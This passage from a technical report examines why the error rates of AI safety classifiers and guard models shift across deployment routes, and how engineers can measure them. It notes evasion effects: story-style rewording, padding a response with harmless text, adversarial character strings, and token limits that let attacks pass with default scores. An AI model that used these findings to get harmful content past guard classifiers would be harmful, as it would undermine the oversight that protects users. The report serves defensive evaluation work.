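The false negative rate (FNR) of HarmBench's judge tripled, rising by 24 points. For the first three judges, the story style had the same effect as a higher threshold, with more misses and fewer false flags. Llama Guard 3 had slightly fewer misses and slightly more false flags. Bullet points changed every judge's FNR by at most 2 points, so a developer who tested only bullet points could wrongly conclude that style has no effect.

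With 50 harmful responses, each one accounts for 2 percentage points of the miss rate. The HarmBench judge missed 18 of the story versions and 6 of the originals, a difference that is hard to explain by chance if most of the changed verdicts went the same way. WildGuard missed 6 story versions and 1 original, and Llama Guard 3 missed 1 story version and 2 originals. These smaller differences could easily be due to chance.

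Diluting each response by adding a long harmless answer after it also affected these judges, raising WildGuard's FNR from 2% to 100% and lowering ShieldGemma's from 50% to 28%. Newer guard models can have similar weaknesses. *Style Over Substance* (2026) reports that adding an educational framing around an unchanged reply reversed 12.3% of Llama Guard 4's "harmful" verdicts, compared with 1% of GPT-4o-mini's.

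### Judging the request or the response

If someone asks a chatbot for a bomb recipe and the chatbot refuses, the request is harmful but the response is not. Whether a classifier should flag the exchange therefore depends on whether it is meant to judge requests or responses. Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000 harmful requests and refuses 950. A classifier that flags all 1,000 exchanges has no errors if it is meant to judge requests, but 950 false positives if it is meant to judge responses.

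*CourtGuard* (2026), a paper on adapting guard models to new policies, describes how the benchmark released with WildGuard separately labels whether the request is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the model refused. Combining these into a single "safe" or "unsafe" label loses information. For example, a model may begin with a refusal and then help anyway, so a refusal label alone doesn't show whether the response is harmful.

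A guard model can also confuse moderating the request with moderating the response. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) tested how strongly the request influences a verdict that should be about the response. Where the two tasks could be confused, the verdict changed in about 30% of cases for WildGuard and several other guard models, and in 6% of cases for LLaDA-Guard, the researchers' own model.

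Most guard models read the whole exchange and predict a single verdict. LLaDA-Guard instead hides some words in the part it has to judge and tries to reconstruct them, once assuming the text is safe and once assuming it is unsafe. Its verdict is whichever assumption makes the actual words more likely. This ties the decision more closely to the response itself. Another remedy is to use separate templates for requests and responses. Lek and colleagues note that guard models with separate templates largely avoid the confusion, but an app that uses such a model still has to choose the correct one.

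Both percentages measure how often verdicts changed, not how often either model was wrong. But they show that an error rate measured on responses can't be assumed to hold for requests, or the reverse, even when the same model handles both.

Formatting can affect whether a guard model correctly identifies which part of a conversation it is judging. *AprielGuard* (2025) tests another guard model in eight languages. It translates the conversations but keeps the English markers that show who is speaking, to help the model distinguish requests from responses. The published results may not hold for an app that translates the markers or leaves them out.

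### Language

*Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) compares guards' error rates on the same requests in English and five other languages. These guards check the steps an AI agent takes for a user. Among guards with at least 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), none caught significantly fewer attacks in any translation, but several blocked harmless steps more often. The false positive rate (FPR) of Nemotron 3.5 30B, an open model from Nvidia, rose by 4.7 percentage points in German, 4.1 in Turkish and 5.0 in Amharic. Gemma 4 26B's rose by 1.1 points in German and 2.9 in Turkish. Smaller guards' FPRs changed less, with some rising and others falling.

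For a guard with an FPR of 1% in English, a rise of 5 percentage points would mean six times as many blocked harmless steps. In *LongGuard*, long inputs mainly increased missed harm, while here translation mainly increased false flags for the larger models. A company that lowers its flagging threshold to catch more harm in long documents could therefore cause even more false flags for its Turkish customers.

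Comparing languages also requires equally reliable reference labels in each. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) compared GPT-5.2's labels with those of two people using kappa, a measure of agreement that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Average kappa was 0.96 in English, 0.73 in Bengali, 0.74 in Javanese and 1.00 in Korean and Swahili. With only 30 items per language, a few disagreements could account for these gaps. But if GPT-5.2 really is less reliable in Bengali, a team that uses its labels as the reference could mistake GPT-5.2's errors for a change in the classifier's error rate.

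## Differences in model version, provider, threshold and number of checks

Two routes can send the same text and prompt to a model with the same name and get different verdicts, because vendors update their models, compress them and run them on different hardware. Two routes can also turn the same score into different actions.

### Model updates

Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, had several versions of the same models rate the same submissions to ICLR 2027, a machine learning conference, using an identical prompt. Ratings ran from 1 (clear rejection) to 4 (clear acceptance). Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, gave 18 of 22 papers a 3 or 4. Opus 5.5, released in September, did so for 3 of 24. Rerunning either version moved only one paper across the boundary between 2 and 3. On a random sample of 183 other papers, the share rated 3 or 4 fell by 52 percentage points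 from Opus 4.6 to Opus 5.5.

Reviewing papers is a different task from moderating content, and the conference had not yet decided which papers to accept. But the earlier formula for the share of flagged inputs applies whatever the correct labels are. If a rating of 1 or 2 counts as a flag, the flagged share rose by 52 points, so either the FPR rose by at least 52 points or the FNR fell by at least 52 points.

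A new threshold could correct some of this. Guo also asked the models to estimate each paper's percentile among all submissions. On 57 papers, the two versions' percentiles had a rank correlation of 0.73, although their shares of 3s and 4s differed by 44 points. Two runs of the same version correlated at 0.87 or more, so the update also changed the order of the papers. When Guo told the models that about 30% of submissions are accepted, the gap on the first sample grew from 68 to 79 points. Some updates had smaller effects, and five of the eleven steps between consecutive generations that Guo compared moved the share by 12 points or less.

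*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar jump in a real product. MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools, uses language models to check its tools' answers. When a vendor upgraded the model behind the check for factual errors, the share of answers that passed fell from 97% to 11% in a day. The team had to spend time confirming that the answers were no worse than before.

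*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) compares three versions of Meta's Llama Guard on the same benchmarks. The table gives the FPR followed by the FNR.

| Benchmark | Llama Guard | Llama Guard 2 | Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat, prompts | 1.4% / 53.0% | 3.1% / 62.7% | 5.0% / 50.0% |
| XSTest, prompts | 15.2% / 17.0% | 7.6% / 12.5% | 2.8% / 18.0% |
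| HarmBench, responses | 12.9% / 47.0% | 19.3% / 21.5% | 35.3% / 3.7% |

From the first version to the third, the false positive rate more than tripled on ToxicChat but fell by four-fifths on XSTest, so a developer could not have predicted one change from the other.

These three versions have different names, so a developer would notice the switch. Some APIs make changes harder to notice. According to *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (2026), OpenAI let developers request a dated version of a model in spring 2026, while Anthropic and Google did not. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) warns that aggregators, which sell access to many vendors' models through one API, may send requests for one model to several providers that compress it differently, so a developer who specifies the same version each time may still get different compressed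 forms of the model.

Silent changes may still be rare. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found no silent drift when twelve models on Amazon's Bedrock platform scored the same twelve essays at the start, middle and end of data collection. But the collection seems to have lasted only about two days.

### Probes and shifted embeddings

Updates could be especially risky for classifiers that read a model's internal numbers. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues trained simple classifiers to recognise toxic comments from embeddings, the vectors that a language model computes to represent a text (*I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, ICLR 2026 workshop). When they disturbed the embeddings by 0.02 and left the classifiers unchanged, the AUC fell from 85% to 50%, which is chance level. Average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and the classifiers made 72% of their errors with high confidence, so a team that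 monitored confidence alone might not notice the failure.

Sahoo and colleagues simulated these disturbances without updating any model. They list the size of the shifts that real updates cause as an unknown.

The simulated shift also seems much larger than the turn of about 1 degree in the embedding that the paper describes. The paper's formula adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each of 896 coordinates. The noise has a total length of about 0.02 × √896, or 0.6, so adding it to an embedding of length 1 turns the embedding by about 31 degrees.

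One degree is about right for another of the study's tests, which adds the same vector of length 0.02 to every embedding. But this shift moves every score by almost the same amount and keeps the inputs in nearly the same order, so it should hardly affect the AUC. The study reports that performance collapses to near chance for larger shifts of this kind too, which is hard to explain.

Tests on real changes found milder effects. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) trained probes to detect harmful prompts on four base models, applied them unchanged to later models built from those base models, and concluded that the probes transfer. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) compressed the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to 4 bits and found that the separation between harmful and harmless content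 in the model's activations shrank by only 4.4%.

After a model update, a probe can still rank inputs well but have different error rates. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as stale if its AUC drops by at least 5 points after an update. As with a reworded prompt, an update that raised every score equally would leave the AUC unchanged but change both error rates at a fixed threshold. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) is about this kind of failure.

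### Quantisation

Quantisation stores a model's weights at lower precision, such as 4 bits per number instead of 16, to save memory. The rounding slightly changes what the model computes, and the effect on its answers depends on the method. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) applied five methods to Gemma-7B-Instruct and tested its answers to harmful prompts. Four methods changed the share of safe answers by less than one percentage point, but the fifth, SmoothQuant, made 99.8% of the answers invalid. If a prompted classifier failed in this way and its app let through every input without a usable verdict, the FNR would be close to 100%.

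Most failures are less obvious, and a general quality test can miss them. Of the models tested at 4 bits in *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B best kept its accuracy on a set of medical exam questions but had the largest drop in refusals of harmful medical requests. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) found that 4-bit quantisation lowered the refusal rate of eight small models by 3.6 points on average.

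All three studies test models that answer users, so their results are not classifier error rates. *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4* (2024) tests a guard model, and reports that Meta's 4-bit version had a lower false positive rate in English than the uncompressed model. But the compressed model is seven times smaller, and going from 16 bits to 4 would make it only four times smaller. Meta must have changed more than the precision, so a customer who only quantises another guard model may get a worse result.

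### Providers and serving software

Open models often run on many companies' servers, each with its own software and settings. One possible difference is the chat template, which marks who is speaking in a conversation. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* reports that Kimi K2, an open model from Moonshot AI, did not call tools reliably on the serving software vLLM until it had an updated template.

Moonshot investigated differences between providers after users reported strange benchmark scores. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* reports that many cases came from wrong settings for how the model picks its next word, but that gaps between the official API and other providers were "widespread". Moonshot now publishes tests for providers, including one with long mathematical answers, because damage from quantisation may not show in short ones.

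An earlier version of these tests comes close to checking whether two APIs serve the same model. It sends the official set of prompts to a provider and compares the resulting tool calls with those from Moonshot's own API, according to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*. In the November 2025 results on a copy of Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* page, the official API made 1,958 tool calls, Moonshot's faster Turbo API made 1,984, and Fireworks, an outside provider, made 1,703. The test allowed some randomness, but Fireworks' total was 13% below the official API's, while Moonshot's two APIs differed by about 1%.

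These tests measure tool use and general quality, not classifier errors. But calling a tool is a yes-or-no decision, like flagging a message, so a provider that changes when a model calls tools may well change when it flags messages.

Closed models can differ between platforms too. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025:

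- A routing error sent some requests to servers configured for longer conversations. It affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour. The peak was 0.18% on Amazon Bedrock, and the share on Google's Vertex AI was below 0.0004%.
- A wrong setting on Anthropic's own API occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Other companies' platforms did not have this problem.
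- A compiler bug sometimes removed the most probable next token from the model's options.

The report concerns the general quality of answers and gives no classifier error rates. But the third fault would be especially bad for a classifier that answers with one of two letters, because if the more likely letter disappears, the model picks the other one and reverses its verdict. Anthropic says its usual evaluations did not capture the problems users were reporting.

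### Batching and repeated runs

Even one server can give different verdicts on the same request. Servers save time by processing several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Because computers round their results, a different order can give a slightly different sum. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) identifies this rounding effect as the most common source of such variation. The variation persists at temperature zero, a setting that makes the model always pick its most probable token.

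These tiny differences matter when two options are almost tied. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) ran a small Qwen model on the same texts one at a time and in batches of 32. The model's top choice of token changed in 62 of 32,640 cases, or 0.19%. All 62 were among the 1,405 cases in which the scores of the top two tokens differed by less than 0.05. A classifier that chooses between two letters should therefore be most likely to change its answer when L(x), the log of the ratio of their probabilities, is very close to zero.

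In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, Kadadekar (2026) tested how batching affects refusals. Automatic scoring first suggested that batching changed 0.51% of the results on safety prompts. A human reviewer judged only 17 of 63 candidate changes to be real, which implies a rate of about 0.16%. In a larger test with 15 models, the rate ranged from zero to 2.39%. Batching caused at least some of the changes. Of 55 cases that had changed before, 22 changed again on standard software, and none did when the software made results independent of batch size.

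Prompted judges can be much less stable. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) repeatedly asked four judges on one cloud platform which of two answers was better, at temperature zero and with a fixed model version. Between 0.13% and 9.7% of verdicts flipped, depending on the judge. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) reran a judge and got a different outcome for 21.2% of prompts, although the overall score moved by only about one point.

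Comparing two good answers probably produces more near-ties than checking messages for harm. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), 2.5% of a guard model's verdicts on text changed across five runs with some deliberate randomness. Two runs with the same false positive rate may still flag different people.

### One score, several thresholds

If the developers of the homework app keep the scores from a test on 10,000 benign and 100 harmful messages, they can calculate the error rates for any threshold.

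| Threshold | Benign messages flagged | FPR | Harmful messages passed | FNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 1% | 10 | 10% |
| 0.7 | 40 | 0.4% | 20 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.1% | 40 | 40% |

A vendor could truthfully advertise an FPR of 0.1% or an FNR of 10% for this classifier, but no threshold in the table gives both.

Developers have a real choice of threshold only if the scores vary enough. In Guo's study, twenty models gave one of the two middle ratings in 473 of 475 reviews. GPT-6.1 Sol gave a 2 to 23 of 24 papers, so a threshold of 3 would reject nearly all of them and a threshold of 2 almost none. Asking for a finer score, such as a percentile, can help. On papers from the previous year's conference, the same model's ratings separated accepted from rejected papers no better than chance (an AUC of 0.49), while its percentile estimates had an AUC of 0.66.

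### Several checks in one session

The share of sessions with at least one false flag depends on how the errors are spread, as in the earlier session example. If errors are independent and each of a session's k benign messages has an FPR of p, the share is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. The table gives this share for an FPR of 0.5% per message.

| Messages in the session | Errors always coincide | Errors are independent | Errors never coincide |
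|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 20 | 0.5% | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 39.4% | 50% |

If errors always coincide, the classifier flags every message in one session out of 200 and none in the others. Real sessions probably fall between this case and independent errors, because messages in a session tend to be about the same subject.

Anthropic's routing error accumulated in a similar way. It affected at most 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in any hour, but about 30% of the people who used Claude Code during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so the errors reached fewer users, with more errors each, than if they had been independent.

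Clustering has the opposite effect under some decision rules. The API in the earlier example sends a session to a reviewer after its second flag. With 20 benign messages per session and an FPR of 0.5%, independent errors would send only 0.45% of sessions to a reviewer. If every session with a false flag had exactly two, 5% of sessions would go to a reviewer. The API checks the whole conversation each time, so a sentence that triggers one false flag could easily trigger another on the next turn.

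### Two stages that must agree

Some routes block a message only if two classifiers flag it. Suppose the first flags 800 of 10,000 benign messages, a false positive rate (FPR) of 8%, and the second flags 500 of the same messages, an FPR of 5%. If their errors are independent, the second flags 5% of the first one's 800, and the route blocks 40 messages, or 0.4%. If the first also flags all 500 messages that the second flags, the route blocks 500, or 5%.

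Multiplying the two rates is therefore correct only if the errors are independent, which is unlikely when both classifiers tend to flag the same harmless messages, such as a toxicology student's questions. The correct multiplier for the first classifier's FPR is the second's FPR on the messages that the first has flagged, which here could be as high as 62.5% (500 of 800). The same applies to the Gemini system described earlier, in which a language model classifies only the prompts for which a probe's result is uncertain.

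Requiring agreement also increases misses. If two classifiers each miss 10% of harmful messages, the route misses 19% when their misses are independent, and from 10% to 20% otherwise.

### Twenty-one evaluators in education

MagicSchool's checks combine several of these choices. Rohlfs and colleagues describe 21 evaluators, each checking for one kind of failure in an AI response, such as a factual error or a missed sign that a student is in distress. The evaluators run after the response is sent and pass suspected failures to analysts.

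Most of these flags were false. A second model re-examined 140,000 flags from six months of use and did not confirm 94% of them. On a benchmark of 2,482 difficult synthetic cases, the evaluators raised 4,002 flags, of which only 24 were correct, or about 166 false flags for each correct one. Rohlfs and colleagues conclude that when real failures are rare, even a 1% false positive rate produces far more false flags than correct ones.

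Three measures were meant to reduce the false flags: choosing a suitable model for each evaluator, making the instructions stricter about what counts as a failure, and using panels. A panel runs the same model with the same instructions up to five times and raises a flag only if every run finds a failure. It stops at the first pass, so a response that passes usually needs little more than one run. Sixteen of the 21 evaluators use a panel, and the other five use a single run.

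After the changes, the evaluators gave 21 verdicts on each of the benchmark's 2,482 cases. They raised 88 flags, of which 43 were correct, and the false positive rate fell from roughly 7.6% to 0.09%. They also caught all 570 cases in a separate set of severe failures.

The panels probably account for only a small part of this improvement. In an early test on three evaluators, going from one run to three without changing the instructions reduced the flags by about 40%. If the errors had been independent, three runs would have reduced an FPR of 1% to one in a million. The reduction was smaller because extra runs don't help with benign inputs that the model flags every time. If p(x) is the probability that a single run flags benign input x, a panel of k runs flags it with probability p(x)ᵏ, and the panel's FPR is the average of this over all benign inputs. Rohlfs and colleagues think the new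 instructions helped most, though they did not test each change separately.

Stopping at the first pass makes it easier to miss real failures. If each run independently has a 90% chance of catching a failure, a panel of five catches it only 59% of the time. Rohlfs and colleagues say the rule would be unsuitable for front-line moderation. Their severe cases were deliberately obvious, so catching all of them is only weak evidence about borderline failures. Some evaluators had as few as 12 such cases, and a perfect score on 12 is compatible with a true catch rate of 73.5%. The team also used the same benchmark to choose the settings and measure the result, so the false positive rate on new cases is probably higher than 0.09%.

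## How to measure the error rate of each route in use

A company that wants an error rate for each of its products can get one in six steps:

1. List the routes that appear in production logs.
2. Group the routes that demonstrably run the same configuration.
3. Rank the remaining groups by traffic, by the cost of an error and by how far they are from anything already tested.
4. Send labelled inputs through each group's real entry point, starting at the top of the ranking.
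5. Record the final prompt text, the model version and the threshold for every input.
6. Compare these records with the logs of real users' requests, to confirm that the test took the same path.

### Finding the routes

It is safer to build the list of routes from a record that every request creates, such as the bill for model calls, than from design documents or the classifier's log. Design documents describe what someone intended to build, and they tend to leave out old app versions that people still use, overnight jobs, and temporary switches that nobody removed. The classifier's log omits any route that skips the classifier, as with Anthropic's contractor chats. If the bill lists 100,000 requests for a day and the log has 99,950 verdicts, 50 requests went unchecked.

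Suppose the company with the homework app and the API does this and finds six routes instead of two.

| Route | Requests a day | Configuration | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homework app, web | 60,000 | March model, threshold 0.5 | None, already tested |
| Homework app, phone | 25,000 | Same recorded settings as the web version | Replay a sample, then group with the web version |
| API | 12,000 | September model, threshold 0.9, whole conversation | Test first |
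| API, streaming | 2,500 | Same as the API, but text reaches the screen before the verdict | Group with the API for verdicts, check the action separately |
| Old phone app | 450 | March model, replies cut at 16 tokens | Test second |
| Staff accounts | 50 | No classifier | Repair |

The engineer replays a few thousand inputs through both the web and phone versions, because their verdicts may differ even when their listed settings match. Even if the verdicts match, the two versions may receive different questions. If pupils type less on a phone, for example, the phone version would need its own sample of traffic or a reweighted error rate.

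The API is the first route to measure because it has a lot of traffic and differs from the tested app in every respect. The old phone app has few users, but its limit on replies could disable the classifier. The harm from an error can outweigh both traffic and difference from the tested app. A route with 50 requests a day might need to be measured first if a single missed request could let an AI agent send money to a criminal.

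One product can also contain several routes. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes an image generator with an optional thinking mode that can search the web. A filter that reads only the user's prompt would miss anything harmful that the search adds, so a tester should treat image generation with and without thinking as separate routes.

### Running the test

The tester should use an ordinary customer account and send requests as a customer would, because calling the classifier directly skips the preprocessing and a staff account may have exemptions. Each input needs a new session, since earlier messages could affect the classifier's output. Each input also needs an ID that the engineer can find in the logs. Sending hundreds of harmful inputs from one account may get it suspended, and the service would then block every request regardless of the classifier's output.

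Benign inputs should come from the route's own traffic. The people who label them should not see the classifier's verdict first, because it could influence their judgement in borderline cases.

A test can go badly wrong if it differs from the route in a single setting, such as the limit on reply length. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, studied the use of reasoning models as classifiers. These models write hidden reasoning before their answer, and that reasoning counts toward the limit. If the limit is tight, the model runs out of tokens before it reaches a verdict, the reply comes back empty, and the software may fill in a default score. With a limit of 16 tokens, three reasoning models (OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro) each returned no valid scores in 100 attempts.

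The limit also affected harmful inputs more than harmless ones. o3 gave valid scores for half of the harmless prompts at a limit of 46 tokens, but needed 117 tokens to do so for half of the attacks. At a limit of 80, most harmless prompts would therefore get a real score and most attacks would get the default. If the default is below the threshold, those attacks pass. A tester who sent only harmless prompts could easily miss the problem. (Leong measured this difference on o3 alone, and the attacks were also longer and contained odd strings of characters, so harmfulness may not be the cause.)

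The record for each input should include the raw reply and the verdict that the software extracted from it. It should also include any scores, so that the engineer can try other thresholds later. For example, OpenAI's moderation service returns an overall flag, along with a flag and a score for each category. In some cases it also returns the type of input that triggered the category. If the service attributes a flag to an image, the image must have reached the classifier.

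Finally, the engineer compares the test's records with records of real requests from the same day. The prompt template, model version and threshold should match, as should features such as input length. If the classifier received about 200 tokens per test input but 1,500 per real request, the app is probably adding conversation history or documents that the test left out.

### How many inputs to use

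If an engineer sends a route 3,000 benign inputs and none are flagged, they can say with 95% confidence that the route's FPR is under 0.1%. If the true FPR were 0.1%, the chance of getting no flags would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, and a higher FPR would make it even lower. A common shortcut for estimating the 95% upper limit on the FPR after a run with no flags is to divide 3 by the number of inputs.

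Many good routes would fail this test. A route with a true FPR of 0.05%, half the limit, would produce no flags in 3,000 inputs only 22% of the time. A test that allows one flag needs about 4,750 inputs. The engineer has to choose between these designs before starting, because if inputs are added until the route passes, the result no longer has 95% confidence.

The 3,000 inputs must also be independent. Suppose they come from 150 sessions with 20 messages each, and the classifier tends to flag all of a session's messages or none. The test then contains only 150 independent cases, and zero false positives would show only that the FPR is below 2%. Taking one message from each of 3,000 sessions avoids the problem.

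For an FNR, the usual aim is an estimate with a small margin of error rather than an upper limit. To estimate it within m at 95% confidence, the engineer needs about

n = 1.96² × FNR × (1 − FNR) / m²

harmful inputs. An FNR near 5% requires about 456 for a margin of 2 percentage points, and about 1,825 for a margin of 1 point. If the FNR turns out to be 20%, the 456 inputs give a margin of 3.7 points.

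Finding that many harmful inputs is often the hardest part. At a base rate of 0.1%, reviewers would have to read about 456,000 random requests to find 456 harmful ones. Most teams will have to collect or write them instead, so the overall FNR will depend on the mix of inputs they choose. Separate rates for each type of harm are more useful, but they need larger samples. If the 456 inputs are split equally among eight types, each type has only 57, and a measured FNR of 5% for one type has a margin of error of almost 6 percentage points.

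### Comparing two routes

To check whether two routes have the same false positive rate (FPR), an engineer should send the same inputs through both. Suppose 2,000 benign inputs go through routes A and B. Both routes flag 14 of them, A alone flags another 6, and B alone flags another 22. A's FPR is 1.0% (20 of 2,000) and B's is 1.8% (36 of 2,000), a difference of 0.8 percentage points.

With s for the inputs that only A flags and t for those that only B flags, an approximate 95% interval for the difference is

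(t − s)/n ± 1.96 × √[s + t − (t − s)²/n] / n.

This gives about 0.3 to 1.3 points. If the two routes had the same FPR, A and B would be equally likely to be the one that flagged the input in each of the 28 disagreements, and a split at least as uneven as 6 to 22 would occur only about 0.4% of the time. So B almost certainly flags more harmless inputs than A.

Running the same inputs through both routes makes the comparison more precise, because inputs that both routes flag or both pass add no noise to the difference. If each route had its own set of 2,000 inputs and the two FPRs were the same, the interval would run from 0.1 to 1.5 points. The engineer would then need about twice as many inputs on each route to match the paired test's precision.

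Whether the difference matters depends on the equivalence margin, the largest difference the company can ignore in practice. If B receives 12,000 requests a day, 0.5 points is about 60 extra false flags, and the company might decide that its support staff can handle that many. It has to set the margin before the test, or it may be tempted to choose one that fits the result.

The test shows that the routes are equivalent only if the whole interval lies between −0.5 and 0.5 points. This interval runs from 0.3 to 1.3, and the estimate of 0.8 is outside the margin, so the test doesn't show equivalence. It also doesn't show that the true difference exceeds 0.5, because the interval includes values between 0.3 and 0.5.

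A small test that finds no statistically significant difference does not show that the routes are equivalent, though people often conclude that it does. The table compares the test above with a smaller and a larger one.

| Benign inputs | Only A flags | Only B flags | Difference in points (95% interval) | Significant difference | Equivalent within 0.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 3 | 1.0 (−1.0 to 3.0) | No | Not shown |
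| 2,000 | 6 | 22 | 0.8 (0.3 to 1.3) | Yes | Not shown |
| 50,000 | 100 | 160 | 0.12 (0.06 to 0.18) | Yes | Yes |

The smallest test shows no significant difference because it is too small to detect one. B's FPR could be 3 points higher than A's, though this interval is very rough because there are only four disagreements. The difference in the largest test is significant but too small to matter.

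Showing that two routes have equivalent FPRs usually takes more inputs than people expect. If the routes have the same FPR but disagree on 1.4% of benign inputs, as in the test with 2,000 inputs, the engineer would need about 5,900 inputs for an 80% chance that the interval for the FPR difference falls within 0.5 percentage points of zero. If the routes disagree on far fewer than 0.5% of benign inputs, a replay can show equivalence without a paired test, because the difference between their FPRs can't exceed the disagreement rate.

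### Finding what the classifier missed

Companies often have people review the requests that a classifier flags, which gives the precision. In the earlier confusion matrix, reviewers would find that 90 of the 1,089 flagged requests were harmful, or about 8%. The review also gives a good estimate of the FPR when harm is rare, because reviewers can divide the 999 false flags by all 100,000 requests, nearly all of which were benign.

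Reviewing only flagged requests gives no estimate of the FNR. The classifier in the matrix missed 10 harmful requests, for an FNR of 10%. If it had missed 1,000, the FNR would have been 92%, but the reviewers would have seen the same flags.

To find the misses, someone has to read requests that the classifier passed, which is possible only if the company stores them. A simple random sample is rarely enough. The classifier passed 98,911 requests, of which 10 were harmful, so a sample of 3,000 would contain no misses about 74% of the time. Finding none in 3,000 shows only that fewer than 0.1% of the passed requests are harmful. There could still be about 99 misses, which would make the FNR 52%.

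A second classifier can help reviewers decide what to read. Leong used an automated attack to find character strings that made a DeBERTa classifier score harmful prompts as safe. Llama Guard, which the attack had not targeted, flagged 37 of the 49 prompts that got past DeBERTa. In a test of cheap general-purpose models, GPT-4o-mini flagged 41 of 49 attack prompts and 0.7% of 1,000 harmless ones.

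If GPT-4o-mini had the same error rates on the 98,911 passed requests, it would flag about 700 of them, and reviewers would find about 8 of the 10 misses by reading those. But nobody has measured its error rates on this traffic, and both classifiers could miss the same kind of harm, so the reviewers also need to read a random sample of the 98,200 or so requests that both passed. If they read 3,000 of these, each harmful one they find represents about 33 misses, so finding one would raise the estimated FNR from 8% to 31%.

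Because this estimate is so unstable, a company also needs the test with known harmful inputs. That test gives a precise FNR for the types of harm the team included. The sample of passed requests is still useful because it may reveal types the team didn't think to include.

### Estimating how much traffic is harmful

The share of requests that a classifier flags is often a bad estimate of the share that are harmful. In 1978, Rogan and Gladen published a correction for the same problem in disease screening. It solves the earlier formula for the flagged share, p = b(1 − FNR) + (1 − b)FPR, for the base rate:

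b = (p − FPR) / (1 − FNR − FPR).

Suppose the classifier flags 3% of a route's requests and catches 90% of the harmful ones. The table shows how strongly the estimated base rate depends on the FPR. The last column gives the precision that each estimate implies.

| Assumed FPR | Estimated share of harmful requests | Implied precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2.8% | 84% |
| 1% | 2.2% | 67% |
| 2.5% | 0.6% | 17% |
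| 3.5% | −0.6% | Impossible |

If the company uses a 1% FPR measured on another route when the true FPR on this one is 2.5%, it will estimate almost four times as much harm as there is. The FNR matters much less here. With an FPR of 1%, changing the FNR from 10% to 20% raises the estimate only from 2.2% to 2.5%.

Medical papers on the correction warn about error rates measured in other settings. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes that the method requires unbiased accuracy estimates for the given application. *From case counts to probability sampling*, a simulation of pandemic surveillance, describes the estimate as unbiased in large samples if the test's characteristics stay constant. A classifier may not meet this condition if its vendor updates it without notice.

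A negative estimate is a warning, because the true share can't be negative. Either the assumed FPR is too high for this route or the samples are too small. Some researchers replace negative estimates with zero, as *Estimating cutoff values for diagnostic tests to achieve target specificity* does for antibody tests. That paper also uses its cut-off's target specificity instead of a measured one, to avoid splitting a small training set. These choices may be sensible when blood samples are scarce, but a company that replaced its routes' negative estimates with zero would lose the warning.

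Reviewers can also check the FPR by measuring precision. Of 200 flagged requests, they should find that about 135 are harmful if the FPR is 1%, and about 34 if it is 2.5%.

Researchers now apply the correction to language models that judge other models' answers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses it to estimate what share of a model's answers are correct when the judge makes mistakes. The paper measures the judge's error rates on a calibration set, a sample with trusted labels, and gives a confidence interval for the corrected estimate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives how the estimator behaves in large samples, assuming the calibration and test samples are independent.

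A small calibration set can make the correction almost useless. If the judge or classifier flags 3 of 300 benign calibration inputs, its measured FPR is 1%, but the 95% interval runs from 0.2% to 2.9%. In the example above, that uncertainty alone means the share of harmful requests could be anywhere from 0.1% to 3.1%. With 30 flags in 3,000 inputs, the range for that share narrows to 1.8%–2.6%.

The correction also breaks down for poor classifiers. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* points out that the denominator is zero when a test is as likely to flag a healthy person as an ill one. The flagged share is then the same however many people are ill. A slightly better classifier still magnifies errors. If the FPR is 30% and the FNR is 50%, the denominator is 0.2, so a 1-point error in the flagged share becomes a 5-point error in the estimate. *Bias and Uncertainty in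 LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) finds in simulations and a case study that corrected estimates can degrade sharply as the judge gets worse, for single models and comparisons between models. It also reports that researchers routinely publish raw judge scores with no correction or confidence interval.

### OpenAI's classifier for images of child abuse

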